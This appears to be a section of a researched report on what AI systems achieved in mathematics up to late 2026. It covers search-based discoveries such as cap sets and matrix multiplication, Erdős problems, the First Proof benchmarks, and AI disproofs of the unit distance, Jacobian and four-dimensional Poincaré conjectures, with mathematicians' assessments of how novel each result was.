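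An A rating also allows more human involvement than it might suggest. In the one A2 paper, the AI found the key idea on its own, but people posed the questions, wrote the final text and noticed the success during a wider testing effort in which the AI made no progress on most problems. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) points out that OpenAI's staff made larger choices during the Navier–Stokes run. Whether the run deserves an A or a C depends on whether those choices count as "essential" intervention, a term the scheme doesn't define precisely.

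Other scales define the highest level differently. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), it is "AI as Research Associate", where a person provides the question and an outline of the plan, and the agent fills in the details and carries out the plan. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) considers an AI that pursues whatever it finds interesting, and even a "MathZero" that would rediscover all of human mathematics from the foundations alone. Calling a result "fully autonomous" therefore means little unless the scale is named.

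In *Bolzano*, Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026) apply DeepMind's scheme to their own system. They report new results on eight problems, grading six as publishable research and five as essentially autonomous. As at DeepMind, people involved in building the system assigned the grades. The research group Epoch AI avoids part of this difficulty by rating open problems, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". A problem's significance can then be judged before an AI tries it, although the rating can't account for a surprising method.

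### Have critics moved the goalposts?

People have long complained that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, critics decide the test never measured intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Events in 2026 give the complaint some support. In March, Feng and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no autonomous result had come close to the standard of the top five journals. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Liu reports that many mathematicians think the method was new enough for one of those journals. By September the discussion had shifted, and Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, described a sentiment "echoing throughout the mathematics community" that proofs had always been a proxy for the real goal, human understanding.

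But mathematicians had that goal long before September. William Thurston argued in 1994 that the measure of their success is whether they help people to think more clearly, and solving problems was only one of the 21 items on Tao's 2007 list. Mathematicians applied similar standards to each other's work in 2013, when they celebrated Zhang's bound far more than the much lower bounds that came from optimising it. Su's modest verdict on 186 is consistent with that.

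Those who side with the critics reply that the early tests were badly chosen. Their argument is convincing for competitions. An AI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but, as Liu notes, contests have a fixed syllabus, plenty of past papers to train on and a guarantee that every problem has a solution; research has no such guarantee.

The reply is weaker for famous open problems, because mathematicians treated solving them as an achievement in itself. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, explains that this used to work because whoever solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, which others then taught to students and put in textbooks. So the solution could stand in for all of this. AI can supply the solution without the rest. That is a good reason to change what mathematicians reward, but it doesn't undo what AI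 has achieved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes the tests of importance and resistance, whatever people decide about its explanatory value.

Critics could avoid the charge of changing their standards after the fact by stating the next test in advance. Tao (2026) did this on 5 September, three days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, when he proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution. This is a fair target, but no proof checker like Lean can test for insight, so mathematicians would have to judge the winner.

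## What had AI done in mathematics before May 2026?

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Before then, AI had found some record-breaking examples, won contest medals and settled a number of neglected questions, but few mathematicians would have called any of this a fundamental advance. People and newer systems have since surpassed most of this work, but it shows which abilities AI developed first.

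### Searching with a scorer

The earliest of these results were examples rather than proofs. Many mathematical problems involve finding the largest or most efficient object of some kind, and a computer can quickly measure any candidate. Google DeepMind built three systems that take advantage of this: AlphaTensor (2022), FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025).

FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. Each point is a string of n digits, all of them 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, with 81 cards, and a player can hold at most 20 of them without a matching three. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. Checking every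 choice of 512 points would mean about 10⁷⁷⁹ cases, according to *X-evolve* (2025), a paper on a later search system.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, had a language model write short programs instead of lists of points. The search works like this:

1. People write a program that goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one unless it would complete a line. This always produces a cap set. The only missing part is the function that gives each point its priority.
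2. The language model sees a few of the best priority functions so far and writes a new one.
3. The program runs with the new function, and a scorer counts the points in the resulting cap set.
4. Functions that score well go into a store, which supplies the examples for the next round.

Most of the model's suggestions are useless, but the scorer rejects them. One of the functions eventually produced a cap set of 512 points.

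The largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ when n is large, for some constant C, and FunSearch also raised the proven minimum for C from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This was the biggest improvement in 20 years, but the proven maximum is about 2.756, so most of the gap remained. X-evolve has since raised the minimum to 2.2203.

The 512-point set was still the record in November 2026, when *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* connected it to earlier human work. An older set of 236 points in seven dimensions extends to a nine-dimensional set with layers of 512, 80 and 512 points. Both outer layers are versions of FunSearch's set, and the total of 1,104 points beats the previous nine-dimensional record of 1,082.

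People can also learn from the programs themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers working on a variant of the cap set problem noticed that FunSearch's code treated positions four apart in the same way, and used this symmetry to narrow the search. The method is also cheap. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) reports FunSearch experiments that cost about $10, but warns that a program evolved for one size of a problem usually does badly on other sizes.

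AlphaEvolve is best known for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Treating a 4×4 matrix as four 2×2 blocks and using Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. An earlier system, AlphaTensor, treated the search for better methods as a single-player game. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) explains that the game starts from a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes the product. Each move subtracts a piece that corresponds to one multiplication, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a method for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

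AlphaEvolve uses the same kind of loop as FunSearch but can rewrite whole programs. In May 2025 DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting. DeepMind tried 54 matrix sizes and improved the record for 14. The 48-multiplication method can be applied to blocks within blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix, reaching about 12% of the multiplications for matrices with 4,096 rows. Theorists already had methods that scale better for enormous matrices, and AI improved on those too later in 2026.

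A month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic improved AlphaEvolve's method by removing the complex numbers, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Nobody knows whether 48 multiplications is the minimum. The best proven lower bound is 34, according to *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026).

Hassabis called this result a Move 37 moment. It was surprising, since Strassen's number had stood for 56 years, but it improved a known bound, and people had made the search possible. An AlphaEvolve user has to supply a description of the problem, a crude first program and a scorer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using the system, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. This kind of search can show that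 48 multiplications are enough, but it can't prove that fewer won't do.

### Olympiad medals

An unfinished proof has no score, unlike a cap set, so DeepMind's proof-writing systems got their feedback from programs that make or check logical deductions. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and a conventional program works out everything that follows from them. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a test in which AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which confirms or rejects each step, so DeepMind could train it much as it had trained AlphaGo, combining a tree search with networks that propose moves and judge positions.

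The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas students get nine hours for all six. A year later a general-purpose model from OpenAI scored 35, enough for gold, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A DeepMind system also scored 35.

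By May 2026, contest problems were becoming too easy to test AI systems. One standard set contains 244 of these problems written in Lean. *From Solvers to Research* collects results for this set, in which the share of problems solved rises from 29% in September 2021 to 99.6% in July 2025.

Contests also leave out much of what researchers do. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) call contests "an artificial domain" and argue that most of the important parts of modern research involve working out the question and building a framework for answering it. Before Perelman could prove the Poincaré conjecture, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new process for deforming them. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still put AI models' ability at "about the level of a contest problem". As the newsletter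 The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out, that judgement was obsolete four months later.

### The Erdős problems

Many minor open questions fall between contest problems and famous conjectures, and a large number come from Paul Erdős. He posed thousands, some with cash prizes, and scattered them over more than 1,000 papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he hoped modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems. The site's "open" label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one, so the problem may already have been solved.

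Confusion over this distinction embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at the company, reported that GPT-5 had helped find solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced in a post solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that he hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post.

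Finding those papers was still useful. Tao started a public wiki to record AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and by early 2026 it listed about 100 problems whose status had changed to solved with AI's help. Scientific American reported that most of this help was literature search.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, both in their early twenties, obtained the first AI solution that seemed new. Barreto was a Cambridge undergraduate, and Price had dropped out of college. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 did poorly when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems to it as easier than they were. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced a solution to Erdős problem 333, but within hours someone pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977.

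On 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the website's statement of the problem was vague, so people had to work out what Erdős had meant before they could accept a proof. Tao called the result a milestone but noted that mathematicians had already proved similar results by similar methods.

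Problem 1196 was harder. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each number a in the set is given the weight 1/(a log a). The question is whether, if every number in the set is larger than x, the weights must add up to at most 1, plus an error that vanishes as x grows. Mathematicians had worked on this for 60 years without success, according to Physics World. In spring 2026 Price gave the statement to GPT-5.4 Pro with no other information, and it produced a proof. Price couldn't check it himself. He, Barreto, Tao and others then wrote a paper on the solution, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*.

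Such a chain starts at a huge number and repeatedly divides by prime powers chosen at random, with suitable probabilities. The chance of landing on a particular number a is about 1/(a log a). Every number in the chain divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of landing on the set's members therefore add up to at most 1, which means the sum of 1/(a log a) over the set is also at most 1, apart from the error in the approximation. The proof used a standard tool in a new way and settled a question that specialists had tried to answer, so it was a better result than the solution to 728.

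### What the success rate measures

Anyone who tries enough neglected problems will solve some, because a few of them are easy. The best-documented case is DeepMind's test of Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, described stage by stage in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Aletheia's checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. People could grade 200 of these, and 137 were fundamentally wrong. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. The team thought five of the other 13 were new. Quanta Magazine later put the number of new solutions at four.

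Nearly a third of the graded answers were correct, but only 6.5% were meaningfully correct, and fewer than 1% of the 700 problems got a new solution. If DeepMind had published only the new solutions, readers couldn't have known whether Aletheia had tried five problems or 5,000. Tao advised the team to give the full figures.

The lowest rate isn't a fair measure of ability either. The 700 included some very hard problems, and nobody expects a mathematician to solve a random sample of them in a week. In May 2026 another DeepMind team solved only 9 of 353 problems (2.5%), but at a few hundred dollars per problem, which is a low cost even with so many failures. A better test is to fix a list of open problems in advance and count how many get solved. Epoch AI (2026) did this in August with 68 open Erdős problems. By about the end of October, under three months later, people and AI systems had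 solved 17 of them, or a quarter.

Tao's wiki has no such list of attempts. Its last figures, from 30 June 2026, show 57 problems where AI worked essentially alone and nobody had found a comparable earlier result, and 116 under collaboration between people and AI. These counts include partial and even incorrect solutions, and some problems appear in more than one category. The wiki is a good record of how people used AI, but its figures can't be used to work out how often AI succeeds.

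### The First Proof experiment

Eleven mathematicians, including Abouzaid and Blumberg, designed First Proof to avoid these problems. They chose ten questions that had come up in their own research and that they had already solved, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They had never put the answers online or mentioned them in a talk, so a model couldn't look them up. Most of the questions were lemmas, the smaller results that researchers prove on the way to a theorem. The team published the questions in early February 2026 with the answers encrypted, and released the answers about a week later.

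In the team's own tests, the best public models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. One of those two questions had a nearly identical proof in the literature. Outside groups that had several models check each other's work added only one more solution, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

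The companies' internal systems did much better. OpenAI at first believed that six of its proofs were probably correct, then withdrew one. DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to have solved six problems, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies at least partly solved about eight of the ten problems. But OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. DeepMind reported no human intervention. Nobody could check either account, so for later rounds the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited experts to grade the answers anonymously.

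| Batch | Maximum length of the human proof | Who ran the systems | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 5 pages | Participants | Public models: 2, or 3 with several models working together. OpenAI: about 5. Aletheia: about 6 |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | Organisers | 7 by at least one of four systems |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | Organisers | 9 by the best system; 7, 4, 3 and 0 by the others |

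The problems and the marking changed each time, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the proofs got longer, and the systems in the last two rounds had no human help. In October, GPT-6 Astra got seven problems right for $36 in total. The winner, ProofCouncil, which coordinates several calls to AI models, cost $1,888. October's marking scheme took points off for wrong proofs because referees waste time reading them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that a system built on Claude Opus 5.5 left five questions blank.

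The June referees' reports are more informative than the scores about how the models worked. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) found that the systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published, and several answers copied that author's terminology without citing the paper. The systems tended to spell out the routine parts of an argument and rush through the hardest step. One system did solve a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees, but none made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

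### Why mathematicians called it incremental

Most of the reasons mathematicians gave in early 2026 for calling AI's work incremental were about the results themselves, and those reasons still hold. Feng and colleagues wrote that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions Aletheia settled, and that none of the five new solutions was worth a research paper by itself. Known methods were enough to solve Problem 728. After the first round of First Proof, Mohammed Abouzaid said the correct proofs had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics" (Scientific American, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Litt complained that the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. In general, the more of the work AI did alone, the easier the problem or the more familiar the method. Timothy Gowers, who would have recommended the unit distance proof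 to a top journal without hesitation, wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to it. The solution to Problem 1196 is the strongest reason not to call everything before May incremental, but it was one result, and only weeks old by then.

Other statements were predictions, though they often sounded like descriptions. Scientific American's article on the first round opened by saying that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues chose lemmas because they thought current systems could not prove the main results of the papers the lemmas came from. That may have been true in February, but it did not show how long it would stay true. Abouzaid's remark about the nineteenth century fairly described the proofs he had seen, but anyone who took it as a limit on what AI could do was wrong by May, when OpenAI's model used sophisticated algebraic number theory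 to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

Litt distinguished the two kinds of claim better than most. He had expected public models to produce two or three correct solutions, which was about right. The companies' results beat his expectations, and he said so within weeks. He also predicted that in five years he would be doing the best work of his life with AI tools, and it's too early to say whether he was right.

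## Were the AI disproofs of famous conjectures new ideas or good searches?

Between May and December 2026, AI systems disproved three conjectures that mathematicians had tried to settle for decades. The conjectures concern distances between points, maps built from polynomials, and four-dimensional spheres. Since one counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, some mathematicians wondered whether the disproofs involved new ideas or the systems had just tried things until something worked. A result can involve both, as with Move 37, which AlphaGo found by searching.

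### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős got more unit distances from the grid by shrinking it. In a large grid with spacing 1, a typical point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes all those distances 1. Each pair involves two points, so the grid now has nearly 8n unit distances. The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying 65 by 17, another prime of this type, doubles the count to nearly 16n.

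But the product grows quickly, and the grid has to be wider than the distance. The best choice for n points gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, C/log log n, slowly shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the count stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, grows like n^(4/3).

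The conjecture is about growth, so disproving it requires an infinite family of point sets and a proof that covers all of them.

*An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model found the counterexample while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The counterexample is a family of sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances for some fixed δ > 0. The proof didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that 0.014 works.

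So there are sets with more than n^1.014 pairs, though the sets may need to be enormous. By a rough calculation, n^1.014 overtakes the count for Erdős's grid only when n has about 10²¹ digits, so nobody could have found this improvement the way FunSearch found its cap set, by building candidates and counting their points.

### Replacing the grid with richer number fields

The points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance 1 from zero, so adding it to any point gives another point one unit away. Each prime that splits into two factors like this provides more such numbers, and therefore more unit distances.

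The model replaced the Gaussian integers with integers from larger number fields. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, the roots of some polynomial, and every number obtained from them by arithmetic. Its degree measures how much larger it is than the fractions alone. Adding i to the fractions, for example, gives a field of degree 2.

A suitable field of degree 2f fits into the complex plane in f different ways, not counting mirror images. Each number in the field therefore has f positions, which can serve as its coordinates in a higher-dimensional space. The construction has three steps:

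1. Take the field's integers, divided by a fixed whole number, and keep those whose coordinates all lie within a fixed window.
2. Find many numbers in the field that have size exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a point in the window moves it one unit in every coordinate, often to another point in the window.
3. Drop all the coordinates except one. This puts the points in the ordinary plane, where they stay distinct and the unit distances survive.

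As f increases, the number of points is at most A^f and the number of unit distances is at least about B^f, for some constants A and B. If B is larger than A, the exponent log B / log A is a constant greater than 1, which disproves the conjecture.

The hard part is making B large enough. In a field of degree 2f, a single prime can split into f pairs of factors, so the number of ways to combine the factors grows exponentially with f. Some of these combinations don't correspond to numbers in the field, but the class number limits how many are lost. The root discriminant measures how spread out the field's integers are, and it tends to rise with the degree. The model needed fields of arbitrarily high degree in which the root discriminant stays bounded and the chosen primes still split completely.

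Class field towers provide such fields. A tower is a sequence of ever larger fields, each containing the one before. Only primes in a fixed set may ramify, which roughly means having a repeated factor in the larger fields. This keeps the root discriminant bounded however high the tower goes. A tower might stop after a few levels, but in 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a condition that guarantees it doesn't. The symmetries of the whole tower form a group, generated by d basic symmetries with r relations between them. If r is at most d²/4, there are too few relations to make the group finite, so the tower never ends.

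In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, who checked the proof, work through an example. They let only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 ramify in the tower and require 101 to split completely at every level. This gives d = 5 and r of at most 6, just under the limit of 6.25. They then add i to each field. This raises the exponent above 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive amount is enough to disprove the conjecture.

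The model's argument used several splitting primes and balanced them carefully against the ramified ones. After reading it, Sawin noticed that one splitting prime is enough, and the mathematicians called the original argument "unnecessarily subtle".

### Could a specialist have found it?

Much of the method was already in the literature, including Golod and Shafarevich's criterion. In 2007, Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar trick to produce useful numbers from splitting primes. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Other mathematicians had used towers since the 1980s to design codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. The proof was new in letting the degree go to infinity in a problem about the plane, and in the two lemmas that turn this into unit distances.

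Sawin explains why people missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick another number field, keep it fixed and take ever larger windows. Every field then gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a more complicated field would help. The model instead kept the window fixed and changed the field.

Jacob Tsimerman had come close. He once looked briefly for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It involves many choices, such as how large the primes and the window should be, and it is hard to keep any intuition about them. He warns that it's always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

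According to Thomas Bloom, finding the disproof required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős kept saying was true, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that existing theorems would complete the proof. In April he had put the problem on a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to show that Erdős problems weren't all trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month. He was a little less surprised when he heard that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised again when he saw that it generalised the grid.

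Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who studied the AI's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, and they had spent as much time looking as they spent on the proof. But nobody had any reason to assemble them. Neither Wood nor Arul Shankar had ever heard of the problem.

This is believable, but telling the experts to look for a counterexample would itself have been important help. Timothy Gowers tries to measure such help by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. His first hint would be "look for a counterexample", and his second would be to generalise the best known construction. Sawin proposed a third, to use number fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size, which he thought would help a lot but probably not be enough. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly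 short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture, about the number of different distances between points, would need a much longer list. But he admits that he had thought about unit distances himself and that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

The others differed mostly in emphasis. Noga Alon stressed that many excellent researchers had tried and failed, and he found the answer surprising. Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. He compared it with a few other well-known problems that were solved by short, clever arguments, and suspects that people are about to discover many more such cases. Shankar thought the model had shown it could have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Victor Wang noted that growing degree had precedents in combinatorics, and wondered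 whether mathematicians who put their work online had intended companies to use it this way.

Shankar also read the model's reasoning. Most of it was about building a counterexample, and the model quickly went through a wide range of ideas before it found the crucial one and worked it out methodically. So the model did search, but through mathematical ideas rather than sets of points. Experts saw an edited version of the reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, so it may look more purposeful than the original.

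Wood adds that the result doesn't show how often AI's claimed proofs have been wrong. She also objects that the AI's paper doesn't cite closely related work, which may well have been in the model's training data.

Even so, this is a better candidate for a mathematical Move 37 than anything AI had done before. In Boden's terms, it combined familiar ideas, but it included a step that an expert had considered and not pursued, and that step turned out to be right.

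### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, nearby inputs go to different outputs, so the map can be reversed locally. The Jacobian conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the entire original map.

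For one variable this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant, non-zero slope is a straight line. The mathematician Stephen Smale included the general conjecture in his 1998 list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. He credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample the same day in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

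The map takes (x, y, z) to these three outputs:

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these, 1 + xy is −1/2, and the outputs are:

- A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

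No map can reverse this, because it would have to send one point back to three places.

It remains to check that the determinant is constant. One way is to assume that x isn't zero and use p = 1/x, q = y + 1/x and C as coordinates instead of x, y and z. The first two outputs then become much simpler:

A = q² + pq − Cq³

B = 2p + 4q − 3Cq²

The third output is C itself, so the determinant in the new coordinates is q(4 − 6Cq) − 2(2q + p − 3Cq²), which simplifies to −2p. The change of coordinates contributes a factor of x, and since p = 1/x, the full determinant is −2. It must also be −2 where x is zero, because polynomials are continuous.

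These formulas also explain why several inputs share an output. Eliminating p gives Cq³ − 2q² + Bq − 2A = 0. Recovering the input from A, B and C means solving this cubic for q, and a cubic usually has three solutions.

Tao gives a more geometric explanation in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Suppose a map takes a linear polynomial and a quadratic polynomial to their product, a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any of them can belong to the linear factor, so three pairs give the same product. But if the linear factor's root is different from the quadratic's roots, it remains clear which root is which after a small change to the product, so the map is locally reversible.

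The remaining difficulty is that the conjecture is about ordinary space, and the set of all these pairs has a different shape. On one three-dimensional slice, however, the pairs match up with ordinary space. Tao called this a miracle and didn't have a fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

The map is much easier to check than to find. Its outputs have degree up to seven, so their determinant could have degree 18 and contain 1,330 different terms. All but the constant term have to vanish, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip). A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the three outputs together have only 360 to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map.

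That rules out trying coefficients blindly, but Fable could have searched within a well-chosen family of maps. The geometric explanation came after the counterexample, so it doesn't show how Fable found it. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a new idea than the unit distance proof, where outsiders could read at least some of the model's reasoning. The counterexample leaves the two-dimensional case open.

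### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, dated 4 December, does not affect Perelman's theorem, which is about three-dimensional spaces. In four dimensions, two spaces can be topologically equivalent without being smoothly equivalent.

Topologists count two spaces as the same if a continuous map matches up their points and its reverse is also continuous. A stricter requirement is that both maps are smooth, with no corners or infinitely steep places. Manolescu (2022) writes in *Khovanov homology and 4D topology* that four is the lowest dimension in which two smooth spaces can meet the first requirement but not the second. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that any four-dimensional space with the basic shape of a sphere matches the standard sphere continuously. The smooth conjecture was that any such space that is smooth also matches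 the standard sphere smoothly. An exotic sphere is a counterexample, a smooth space that matches the standard sphere continuously but not smoothly.

To prove that a sphere is exotic, someone has to show that no map matches it with the ordinary sphere smoothly in both directions. Finding one map that fails isn't enough. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) gives the example of y = x³, which matches the number line with itself but has a reverse that is infinitely steep at zero. The line still isn't exotic, because y = x matches it with itself smoothly in both directions.

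Topologists do this with invariants, which are quantities or algebraic objects that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly. For decades they had candidate exotic spheres but no invariant that could distinguish one from the standard sphere. In 2009 a group proposed using an invariant from knot theory on one family of candidates. Six days after the group posted the idea, another topologist proved that every sphere in the family was standard.

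According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, OpenAI's six papers run to about 465 pages and use two approaches to the problem. The 177-page lead paper uses skein lasagna modules, which are built from knot theory and record how surfaces can sit inside a four-dimensional space. It constructs surfaces from parallel tori (doughnut shapes) and shows that they give many independent elements of the module. The standard sphere's module can have only one, so the space containing these surfaces must be different from the standard sphere.

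Kim Morrison developed these modules with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) presents the proof as the continuation of a programme that Morrison had helped to develop. Ren and Willis, in *Khovanov homology and exotic 4-manifolds*, had already used lasagna modules to distinguish a pair of four-dimensional spaces that match continuously but not smoothly, though these spaces weren't spheres. The AI therefore followed a direction that specialists already considered promising and got further than they had, whereas the unit distance model took a direction that specialists had avoided.

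The second approach, the one with a Lean proof, counts solutions to certain equations from physics, called nonabelian monopoles. The formal theorem is the plain negation of the conjecture. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes the statement as an adaptation of one in Mathlib, and counts nearly 328,000 lines of Lean in the files it examined. OpenAI hadn't run the Lean check when it added the files to its public collection, but GeekRadar reports that a separate public build accepted the proof using only Lean's standard axioms.

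So exotic four-dimensional spheres exist. The Lean theorem doesn't cover several stronger results in the papers, including that there are infinitely many of these spheres, and it doesn't check the lasagna argument. Morrison joked that without a Lean proof it might be nonsense, and immediately started a project to write one.

### Is AI only good at counterexamples?

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result on a video call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the possibility that it would soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He was careful not to claim that this had happened.

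AI is likely to do well at disproofs for two reasons. Experts who believe a conjecture spend most of their effort trying to prove it, not looking for counterexamples. A model can also spend a long time on an unlikely idea without the career risk a mathematician would face. Both factors helped with the unit distance problem, and they explain why several of the mathematicians felt it had been easier than it looked.

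But counterexamples can take very different kinds of work. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, and anyone who knows some calculus can check it. The unit distance disproof needed a theorem about infinitely many sets of points, and the model had to use towers of number fields to prove it. For the exotic sphere, the proof had to describe the space and also show that no smooth map exists, which is a claim about infinitely many maps. A system that could only produce and test examples could not have written either of the last two proofs.

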